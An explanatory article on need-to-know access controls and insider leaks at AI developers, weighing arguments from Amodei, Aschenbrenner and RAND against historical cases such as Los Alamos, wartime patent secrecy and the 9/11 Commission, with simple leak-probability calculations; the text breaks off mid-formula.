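# Need-to-know access controls and insider leaks at AI developers

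## What AI developers keep secret and where it is held

Under a need-to-know access control, people receive information only if their work requires it. Governments apply such rules to classified documents. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to decide how far to apply them to their own staff, because some of what staff know could save a competitor or a foreign government years of work. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with authorised access to such knowledge, and a leak is any unauthorised disclosure of it, whether careless, principled or for gain. Narrow access reduces what each leak gives away, but engineers also see less of each other's work, and staff who look for dangers in a model may miss something they had no permission to read. People in the field disagree about how narrow access should be. The public evidence is limited,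 and much of it comes from unnamed sources, untried criminal charges or the companies themselves.

AI developers keep two kinds of secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and they are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines this difference. It draws on consultations with twenty experts, most of them from security, and only one counted AI research as an area of expertise. Its account of how attackers work is therefore better supported than its account of how researchers work.

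### The training pipeline and its secrets

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set by training. During training, the model makes a prediction, and software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats across a very large body of text. Developers organise the work into a training pipeline, which consists of data preparation, pretraining, post-training, evaluation and the infrastructure that runs them. The examples below are all now public, so they show the kinds of things developers guard, but not what any particular developer is guarding today.

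To prepare data for training, staff collect text, remove duplicates, filter out junk and decide how much of each kind to keep. These decisions can change how well the finished model performs. Some developers also have an existing model write new training examples, or train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of an insight, but they include new ways of cleaning or selecting data at scale.

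Pretraining is the long, expensive run in which the model learns from most of that data. Its secrets include the architecture, which is the layout of the model's internal calculations. The best-known architecture is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which let models grow much larger on parallel hardware. The secrets also include the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power ("compute") used to train it. One scaling finding, known as Chinchilla, showed that for a fixed amount of compute many developers should train smaller models on more data. This finding can be stated in one sentence, and it changes how a company should spend the whole budget of a training run.

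Post-training turns the raw text predictor into something people can use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training then pushes the main model towards the answers they prefer. Such methods cost little next to pretraining but can produce large jumps in capability. A small team could apply some of them to a model that anyone can download, so a secret from this stage is useful to a wider range of thieves than a pretraining secret.

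Developers use evaluations to learn whether a change helped. The secrets here are the tests and the record of what failed. When the RAND team coded its discussions with experts, it included the importance of knowing what does not work under "insights as ideas". A list of failed approaches is valuable because it lets the reader skip experiments that someone else has already run.

Developers use infrastructure at every stage, and much of it takes a lot of engineering work. It includes software that spreads one training run across many chips, methods that fit a large model into limited memory, and techniques that let a finished model answer users quickly. A training recipe is the combination of techniques, data choices and settings that a developer uses across these stages. The weights, architecture and recipe together make up the model internals.

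### Weights on servers, know-how in many places

It is easy to identify where model weights are held. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. Even the second of the report's five security levels requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out attacks that depend on finding weights on a laptop.

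There is no comparable rule for know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company. Dr Chen, a researcher deciding what data to collect next, asks how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on the data. A colleague answers by pasting the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads the document to her laptop. Within minutes the recipe is in a repository, on a commercial messaging service, on a personal device and in the memory of anyone who saw the message, though nobody has stolen anything yet.

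The story is fiction, but reporting on real companies describes somewhat similar conditions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which relies on unnamed sources, anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details behind many projects. OpenAI replied, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, that the shared repository contains no weights and that the most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories under strict controls.

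The two kinds of secret do overlap a little, since someone who holds the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### Six properties of an insight

Insights vary widely, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to two examples from RAND, one small insight and one large. RAND does not rate them property by property, so several of the entries are only plausible interpretations.

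| Property | Question | A tuning trick | A complete training pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | How much information does it contain? | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job? | Perhaps one small research team | Researchers, engineers and IT staff |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Heads, chat messages, a few lines of code | Repositories, configuration files, documentation |
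| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the model's behaviour? | Often not, if it leaves no signature | In part: outputs and response times give hints |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | Often, with little change | Less well, where the code fits one company's machines |
| Shelf life | How long before others find or surpass it? | Anything from weeks to years | Different parts age at different speeds |

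RAND's team found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how much data it takes up. Weights are both valuable and large, but the central idea of the transformer is compact, and workshop participants thought an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Size therefore protects the pipeline's code much more than the ideas inside it.

A single insight is usually held in several media. If a recipe exists as code, in a document and in its developers' memories, an attacker could steal the code, steal the document or draw the recipe out of the developers through clever questioning. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular controls to particular types of insight.

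### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model without doing any research of their own, although running a large model still takes suitable hardware. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a foreign rival might well prefer to steal a finished model, because the cost of the largest training runs is approaching $1 billion and the necessary chips are under American export controls. The article adds that, to catch up with the leaders, the rival would have to take the model while it was still internal, because by the time of public release the developer has had months to make further progress.

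A stolen recipe is valuable for the models that the thief can build with it later, and it may remain useful from one generation to the next. RAND gives the example of RLHF. Someone who obtained the method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards markedly more usable.

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. On that average, a developer one year behind in technique needs roughly three times the compute to match its rival. The estimate covers the whole field, including published work, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from techniques held inside any one company.

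A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer often cited as proof that clever methods can replace money, has spent heavily. RAND describes it as a case where algorithmic innovation offset a shortage of hardware, but outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on compute covered only the final training run of one model, not the earlier research and experiments. A thief without such resources could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to fill one particular gap.

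### Need-to-know, least privilege and compartments

The vocabulary of access control comes largely from government. The *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on an executive order about classified information. It describes a decision by someone who holds the information that a would-be recipient requires it to carry out official duties. In the invented company, Dr Chen needed to know how efficiency varied with the data. She could have learned this from a short summary, but nobody asked whether she needed the rest.

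Least privilege is a principle for configuring systems. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. For Dr Chen, it would determine which repositories her account can open. Even if a company configures that access correctly, a colleague can still tell her what is in the repositories she cannot open. CIPedia's *Need To Know*, an entry in an online glossary, applies need-to-know to processes and systems as well as people, which makes the two terms nearly interchangeable. The distinction is still useful for AI developers because so much of what they want to protect spreads by word of mouth.

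A compartment is a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people. NIST describes compartmentalisation as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information", which controls access more finely than levels of secrecy can. Seniority alone does not give someone access. The head of the optimiser team might be unable to see the data filters, even though an engineer on the filtering list can.

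### Four kinds of insider event

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so a researcher who resigned last year still qualifies. At AI developers, it helps to separate insider events into four kinds, chiefly by motive.

Carelessness includes both ignoring a rule and making an honest mistake, such as mistyping an email address. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in a University of Nebraska Omaha repository, suggests better training or procedures to address mistakes and better engagement with staff to address negligence. Researchers have many opportunities for both, including conference talks and dinners with friends at rival companies. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026),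 CISA's updated guidance also warns of staff who expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems.

Some people disclose material to a journalist, a regulator or an outside researcher on principle, because they believe others ought to see it. They do not fit obviously into CISA's categories, which define intentional threats by personal benefit or grievance. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for mishandling sensitive information, allegedly including a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). This may have been a disclosure on principle, but the account is largely the company's own. RAND's measures include protected channels for whistleblowers, which give such people an alternative to leaking.

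People who take material to a new employer do so for career or profit. They may copy files. A 2025 US indictment accused a man of uploading a technology firm's proprietary information and leaving to start a company. Often, though, they may take only what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary, and it is hard to separate a researcher's general skill from the old company's methods.

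Espionage involves an outside government or rival firm. Its agents may bribe, threaten or seduce an employee, appeal to the employee's politics, or train a candidate and help that person get hired. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, but the case has not been tried. An employee can also help a spy without knowing it. In what intelligence officers call elicitation, the spy steers a friendly technical conversation towards the detail they want, and the researcher, who is used to talking about work, supplies it. This is espionage by the spy even though the employee is only careless. Limiting access reduces the loss whether or not the employee means to help, because the loss depends on what the person knows, regardless of why they talk.

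### Where insiders rank among attackers

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these classes. The lowest class is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fourth is comparable to a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state, and the fifth is comparable to a thousand specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion.

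Insiders fall in RAND's third class of attacker, alongside criminal syndicates. A disgruntled employee has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to break in to get. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either requires a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The class covers employees who act alone or with modest help. An operative planted by a foreign intelligence service also has that service's resources, and RAND leaves the main structural defences against such people to its fourth security level. The experts judged that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees, since a conversation with one may be enough.

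## The case for limiting each secret to those who need it

In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic had kept the design of its models from leaking. Amodei replied that Anthropic had made architectural changes that let it train models more efficiently, which it called "compute multipliers" because each had the same effect as owning more compute. Over the previous few months, the company had begun telling staff about a given multiplier only if they needed to know about it. As a result, very few people could leak all of the multipliers, though more could leak one.

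Amodei compared the arrangement to intelligence services and resistance cells. Members of a resistance cell know little about the other cells, so a captured member cannot betray the whole movement. According to Fortune (2026), intelligence agencies and armed forces limit who knows a secret for a similar reason. Both kinds of organisation expect that somebody will eventually talk, and they try to limit what that person can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support compartments at AI developers for the same reasons, because each breach exposes less and fewer people hold the complete picture.

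Patel also asked whether a thief could copy a training method from something like a blueprint, or would need skills that are hard to write down. Amodei said that some secrets amounted to a one-line equation and others were more complicated. His remedy for both was to limit the number of people who knew them. If a company of 1,000 people let everyone know every secret, he said, he could guarantee that it had a leaker and a spy.

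He claimed only that the rule made leaks harder, and he conceded that a state would be able to steal Anthropic's weights if it made the theft a top priority. He was describing his own company's practice a few months after it began, and he declined to go into detail. He did not say how many people knew each multiplier, or whether Anthropic had suffered leaks before it adopted the rule. He compared Anthropic's security with that of other companies of about 150 people, and the rule may be much easier to apply at that size than in a company with thousands of staff.

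### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument more urgently in "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript he released in June 2024. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed him earlier that year after a dispute involving a memo he wrote about its security.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with how much compute the secrets save. He estimated that better techniques reduce the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2, which is close to the threefold rate that RAND uses. A developer that kept this progress secret for two years would have the equivalent of ten times the compute of a rival that had learned nothing in the meantime, and a hundred times after four years. Until a couple of years before he wrote, developers published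 most of their methods, so rivals could keep up by reading. The leading companies had since stopped, and he expected the gap to widen for as long as they could avoid leaks.

He then argues that far more people know the secrets than need to. He says thousands of people across the leading laboratories have access to the most important ones, with very little vetting or separation between teams. He thinks that probably only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough. A company could vet a few dozen people, monitor them closely and keep their work separate from everyone else's. Doing the same with thousands would be much harder.

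Aschenbrenner had worked at one of these companies, but he gives no count to support either number. He also accepts that a larger group needs to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough. Much of the value of a secret like the transformer lies in the basic idea, so guarding only the few dozen people who know the details would leave much of that value exposed.

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical models of markets, as evidence that a business can keep short secrets. Several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms stay ahead. This is reasonable evidence for his claim, but weaker evidence for need-to-know rules in particular, because he does not separate their effect from that of pay, contracts or loyalty. Firms that lost their secrets and closed are also less likely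 to come up as examples.

Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from early nuclear research. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. Leo Szilard, another physicist, pressed him not to publish. Fermi thought the request absurd but eventually agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Without Fermi's figures to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner describes as a decisive wrong path. Amodei told Patel that Szilard's example had partly inspired him to show only a few people an early document about scaling.

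The graphite story supports keeping results out of journals, which the leading AI developers already do for much of their work. It doesn't show that Fermi's colleagues should have known less. To justify a need-to-know rule inside a company, one must also argue that secrets are likely to get out through colleagues.

Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that secrecy would slow American research. He accepts that a measure that slowed one company by 10% might hurt it against its competitors. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company avoids a slowdown that all of them would be better off accepting. He argues that the country is clearly better off with a lead that grows at 90% of the old speed than with no lead because rivals steal everything.

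That comparison assumes that wide access loses everything and restrictions lose nothing. Under less extreme assumptions, restrictions can still be worthwhile, but it depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that wide access lets rivals take a share L of new techniques, and that restrictions halve this share but slow research by 10%. The remaining edge is 1 − L with wide access and 0.9 × (1 − L/2) with restrictions, so restrictions come out ahead only if L is more than about 18%. If they stopped leaks altogether, the threshold would be 10%. People who believe that rivals already take most of what American companies discover will therefore find the restrictions clearly worthwhile, while those who believe the share is 5% will reject them.

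Aschenbrenner was firmly in the first group. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, to the Chinese government. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to score because, as Amodei pointed out to Patel, thieves may use what they steal without anyone noticing. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's wider forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A threefold yearly gain would be worth protecting on almost any timetable, but the case for accepting very disruptive measures immediately depends much more on AGI being close.

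### RAND's panel of experts

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both treat the people who know a training secret as one of the main ways it can leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND studied a related question by asking experts which attacks were feasible. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for ten experts, and ten more contributed separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Their final list contains 44 routes an attacker might use to obtain an insight, from unpatched software to an armed break-in. They took 38 of these from the earlier work on model weights and added six, including elicitation and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

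The experts judged, yes or no, whether each route was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. The team pooled the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5, then compared these scores with the experts' views of the defences to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

The participants were most concerned about human sources. RAND's category covers former employees and pressure on the company as a whole, as well as spies' approaches to individual staff. Participants worried in particular about staff who give away information unintentionally. Attacks through the outside software that developers build on also scored highly for every class of attacker.

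An exercise of this size can show that specialists from several fields share a concern and can turn up attacks that a small team would have missed, but it cannot rank 44 routes with much precision. If 16 out of 20 randomly chosen experts called a route feasible, the true share among all such experts could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. RAND invited its participants rather than choosing them at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Three of them specialised in human intelligence, which may have made spies more prominent in the discussion. The team refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments, and the report's list of tables includes none for the ratings. Outsiders therefore can't check how far human sources were ahead of the other categories.

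Experts' answers also depend on what they are asked. A feasible attack can still be rare, so a high score does not give the yearly chance of a leak. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society where progress on AI security mattered most. Several of the researchers also worked on the RAND project. The leaders put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first, and none of their top ten priorities concerned insiders or compartments, although the wider agenda includes vetting personnel. They were considering the whole field of AI security, while RAND's panel was considering how someone might steal a technique.

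RAND reports strong agreement among participants that developers need compartments to protect insights, but sharp disagreement about measures that would seriously damage productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They differed over whether the benefit justified the expense in a particular company. RAND takes no position on which insights a company should protect, so its findings support Amodei's method more than Aschenbrenner's demand that every leading laboratory adopt it.

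### How the chance of a leak grows with numbers

Amodei's remark about a company of 1,000 people can be turned into a short calculation using only hypothetical figures.

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and that people act independently of each other. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and N people all keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

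1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a year (p = 0.001) and 1,000 people know the whole training recipe, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The company would probably lose its recipe within a year even though almost everyone there is trustworthy. For the chance of a leak to reach 95%, which is closer to Amodei's guarantee, p would have to be about 0.003.

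Now suppose the company splits the recipe into ten parts, each known to 50 people. The same five people know all ten parts, and a different group of 45 knows each part and no other. In total, 5 + (10 × 45) = 455 people know at least one part. The chance that one person leaks the full recipe falls to 1 − 0.999^5, or 0.5%. The chance that any given part leaks is 4.9%, and the chance that at least one part leaks is 37%.

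The table repeats the calculation for staff who are ten times more and ten times less reliable.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Full recipe, 1,000 people know everything | Full recipe, five people know everything | Any given part, 50 people know it | At least one part, 455 people know something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 37% |
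| 1% | Over 99.9% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

Splitting the recipe is much better at preventing a total loss than at preventing leaks of any kind. In the middle row, a company that splits its recipe still has more than a one in three chance of losing something each year. Over five years with the same staff, that chance rises to about 90%, although some of the parts may be out of date by then. Splitting the recipe does reduce the average loss, from 6.3 of the ten parts a year to about 0.5.

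How much a single part is worth depends on how the parts combine. Suppose ten techniques together are worth a tenfold increase in compute, and each contributes an equal factor. A thief who gets one of them gains a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, which is useful but far less than tenfold. Compute multipliers may work roughly like this, since Amodei described each as equivalent to having more compute.

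### Where the assumptions fail

People do not leak independently, because a dispute at a company or a rival's recruitment campaign can affect many employees at once. Situational Awareness repeats a story from Aschenbrenner's friends that ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, and that everyone's probability of leaking rises to 1% in the tenth. The average is still one in a thousand, but because the leaks cluster in the bad years, the chance of losing the full recipe in a year under open access drops from 63% to 10%. Splitting the recipe lowers this to 0.5%, a twentyfold improvement, compared with more than a hundredfold when people act independently. In a bad year, the company that split its recipe would lose about four of the ten parts on average.

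People also differ in how likely they are to leak. With open access, this makes little difference, because the company's risk depends almost entirely on the average. It matters much more when only five people know everything, because a foreign intelligence service that learns who they are will concentrate on them. If that attention raised each person's yearly probability of leaking to 2%, the chance of losing the full recipe through them would be 9.6% a year. Aschenbrenner's proposal to vet and monitor the people who hold key secrets partly addresses this problem, since a company can watch five people very carefully. Splitting the recipe also helps against a spy who joins as an ordinary employee, who would normally see only one part.

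The calculation treats the ten parts as separate, but real techniques may not be. If one part contains most of the value, the 4.9% chance of losing that part matters more than the 0.5% chance of losing all ten. In the worst case, a capable rival could work out the rest of the recipe from any one part, and splitting it would have reduced the risk only from 63% to 37%. To get the larger benefit, a company has to divide its knowledge so that each part reveals little about the others. This may be difficult when the techniques were designed to work together.

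The official list of people who know a short secret may be wrong. If each of the 50 people on a list tells one colleague who is not on it, 100 people know the secret, and the yearly chance of a leak rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. Staff who leave also take short secrets with them. If ten people on the list leave each year and the company replaces them, 80 people will know the secret after three years, even though the list still has 50 names. A company has some chance of noticing a thief who copies the files for a large body of code, but its protection for a one-line equation depends mainly on how few people have learned it.

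## The case for wide access inside the company

Splitting a training recipe limits what each person can leak, but it also makes useful connections between the parts harder to spot. In the hypothetical company above, the recipe's ten parts form 45 pairs. With open access, any of 1,000 people might notice that a technique from one part solves a problem in another. After the split, only five people can see both parts of any pair.

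Training problems also tend to cross team boundaries. Suppose the measured error in a large pretraining run suddenly stops falling. The cause could be corrupted text, a badly chosen optimiser setting, a faulty chip or a bug in the software that spreads the work across machines. The engineer who notices the problem may work on only one of these, and may need to see the others' work to know which colleague to ask. If the run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days, each lost day costs about $10 million.

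New techniques often draw on several specialities too. Under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' strictest security level, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They describe this rule as particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas.

Closed projects may also repeat each other's work. If two teams of equal size cannot see each other's results, and a fifth of each team's experiments duplicate the other's, the company wastes a tenth of its research compute. Repeating an experiment can catch mistakes, but only if the teams compare their results. A researcher who cannot see another team's results could end up like Bothe, with a wrong measurement and no second figure to check it against.

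### Vetting and the pool of researchers

Companies that restrict access to their secrets may also vet more strictly the people who hold them, and this can exclude good researchers. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* links tighter security to worries about xenophobia, since a large proportion of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent. The newspaper gives no figures or source for this and does not show that any AI developer has rejected people because of their nationality.

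A hiring rule based on nationality would exclude many good candidates to prevent few leaks. Suppose a company wants to hire 1,000 people, and 200 of its preferred candidates come from a country it distrusts. Each of these 200 has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year, twice the rate for everyone else. Replacing all 200 with other candidates would prevent an average of one leak every five years. The company would lose its preferred researchers for 200 jobs, though nearly all of them would never have leaked anything.

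Nationality did not reliably predict who would leak secrets in the 1940s either. Fermi was Italian and Szilard was Hungarian, and the United States was at war with Italy and Hungary by the time the two physicists' first reactor ran in December 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, a New Yorker, both passed details of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

Need-to-know rules could reduce this problem, because a company that closely vets only the few people who hold its most valuable details can hire more freely for other roles. However, researchers whose nationality keeps them out of the most interesting work have a good reason to leave for a rival, and they would take what they know with them.

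### OpenAI's "information tenting"

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company was developing projects under a system called "information tenting". Only staff whom OpenAI had "read into" a project could see its code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The system covered o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to The Decoder, team members could discuss o1 only with colleagues who also had access.

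One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI staff had "everything or nothing". If an engineer could have solved one problem in o1, OpenAI had to either tell them about the whole project or do without their help. The same person said that the company later began to tell more people only what they needed to know. The complaint is therefore a better argument against coarse compartments than against compartments in general.

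The report also said that development slowed and teams found it harder to work together, and City AM adds that the system frustrated some teams. These outlets were all repeating the Financial Times, so they do not corroborate it, and none says how long any delay lasted. OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to a specific breach. The company finished o1 under these restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have finished sooner without them. It also has a shared code repository, so tenting does not cover all of its work.

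RAND's panel expected similar drawbacks but disagreed about whether the added security justified them. On physical security, opinions differed partly by professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a hostile state. The panel's view of the drawbacks comes mostly from people who design security rules, and researchers who work under those rules might have judged them larger or smaller.

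RAND expects an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it to be a light burden, and expects the serious disruption to come at its two highest security levels. People who favour wide access could therefore accept some need-to-know rules and still object to formal compartments.

### Compartments at Los Alamos

The best-known dispute over compartments was in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, limited workers to what they needed to know. The physicist Edward Condon, whose job at the Los Alamos laboratory included standing in for its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, resigned over this policy in April 1943. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early history, Condon believed the rules would prevent effective contact with the rest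 of the project. He compared the work to doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back".

Oppenheimer stayed and won a partial exception. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium where group leaders usually described their groups' work and where they were stuck. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that people with no connection to a group very often came up with an important idea. Supporters of wide access hope for this benefit, and a strict need-to-know rule would have kept those people out of the colloquium.

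Diven also remembered that staff could discuss everything at the colloquium. A history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes a narrower arrangement. Groves complained that there was too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium raised morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still prohibited discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although this information was vital to Los Alamos. At the laboratory, group leaders could grant access to specific information, and the library kept a list of who could read which secret documents.

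Los Alamos shows that a secret laboratory can let hundreds of researchers hear about each other's problems and still do its job. It doesn't show how much time the colloquium saved, because Diven gives no count of the useful ideas and there was no similar laboratory without one to compare it with. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception that stayed "inside the fence". AI researchers go home at night, attend conferences and move to rival companies, so anything they hear at a company-wide meeting can spread much further. Fuchs got secrets out of Los Alamos despite the fence, although he worked on the bomb's design and would have known a great deal without the colloquium.

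Groves also had far more than one laboratory to protect. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves regarded the scientists' contributions as crucial but as only one of many components of the project. Factory equipment operators could do their jobs without knowing how the bomb worked, while its designers often needed to know about one another's designs. An AI developer could divide its staff in a similar way, with wide access for researchers and narrow access for those who build data centres or sell the product. That would reduce the number of people with wide access without hindering the work much, but it would leave the researchers as a possible source of leaks.

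### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

The evidence of secrecy's drawbacks from the Manhattan Project is only anecdotal. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses patents to try to measure a related drawback. During the Second World War, the US Patent and Trademark Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 of those it received. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The office lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945.

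Gross compared the secret patents filed each year with ordinary patents from the same year and technical field, then looked at how the difference changed over the war. An application from 1940 could stay secret for years, but one from 1945 usually stayed secret for only a few months. He used filing dates because officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, which would skew a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940.

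Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that someone later made a closely related invention, but not that they had read the earlier patent. The difference was clearest among inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the original ideas. He also found that the secrecy orders worked, since technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

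The 15% figure can't be used to estimate how much harm compartments would do inside an AI company, because secrecy orders kept an invention from other firms but let the inventor's colleagues know about it. The orders also delayed patent rights, which made an invention less profitable. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Either the loss of rights or the loss of information could explain that shift. The study is better evidence about what happens when AI developers stop publishing.

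Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations for firms that held research contracts with the government. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that officials sometimes agreed. The contractors also had a government customer for secret work, so permission to share may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that a company could avoid some of the harm from secrecy if it gave its staff a quick way to request access.

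### Information that nobody knew to request

A right to request access helps only people who know the information exists. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US government, made this criticism of need-to-know rules, which assume that people can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

The 9/11 Commission gives the example of a meeting in New York on 11 June 2001, where an FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs to FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole. She knew that one of the men pictured was Khalid al Mihdhar, who became one of the September hijackers. She had also read reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility, but did not mention them because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had a US visa. Nobody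 asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar flew to New York on 4 July, when nobody was looking for him.

When the FBI finally began a search in August, the same analyst told an FBI agent that he could not take part because he was a criminal investigator. The Commission concluded that she had apparently misunderstood the rules. Staff who are unsure about a complicated rule may withhold more than it requires, particularly if they expect punishment only for sharing too much. The Commission found this imbalance in the intelligence agencies. An AI company could easily develop the same imbalance, since its security team will be held responsible for a leak but probably not for a training problem that took an extra week to solve.

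The comparison is limited because the FBI and CIA had separate managers, databases and legal duties, while an AI company can order two teams to cooperate. The Commission also started from a disaster and worked back to the missed connections. This method is good for finding harm from secrecy, but it cannot show how many leaks the same rules prevented.

The Commission wanted agencies to separate the content of a report from the sources and methods behind it, and to circulate only the content as widely as possible. Readers could then request more detail through a system that recorded who had seen what. Dr Chen's colleague could likewise have posted a short summary and kept the full recipe in a restricted document. Other researchers would have known that the recipe existed and whom to ask about it.

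### How long a secret lasts

Some supporters of wide access argue that training secrets expire too quickly to be worth protecting. To test this, suppose that a company has a secret technique that halves the compute it needs for a given result. A rival lacks this technique but otherwise improves at the same rate as the rest of the field. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time in months that the rival needs to reach the company's present position is:

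t = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

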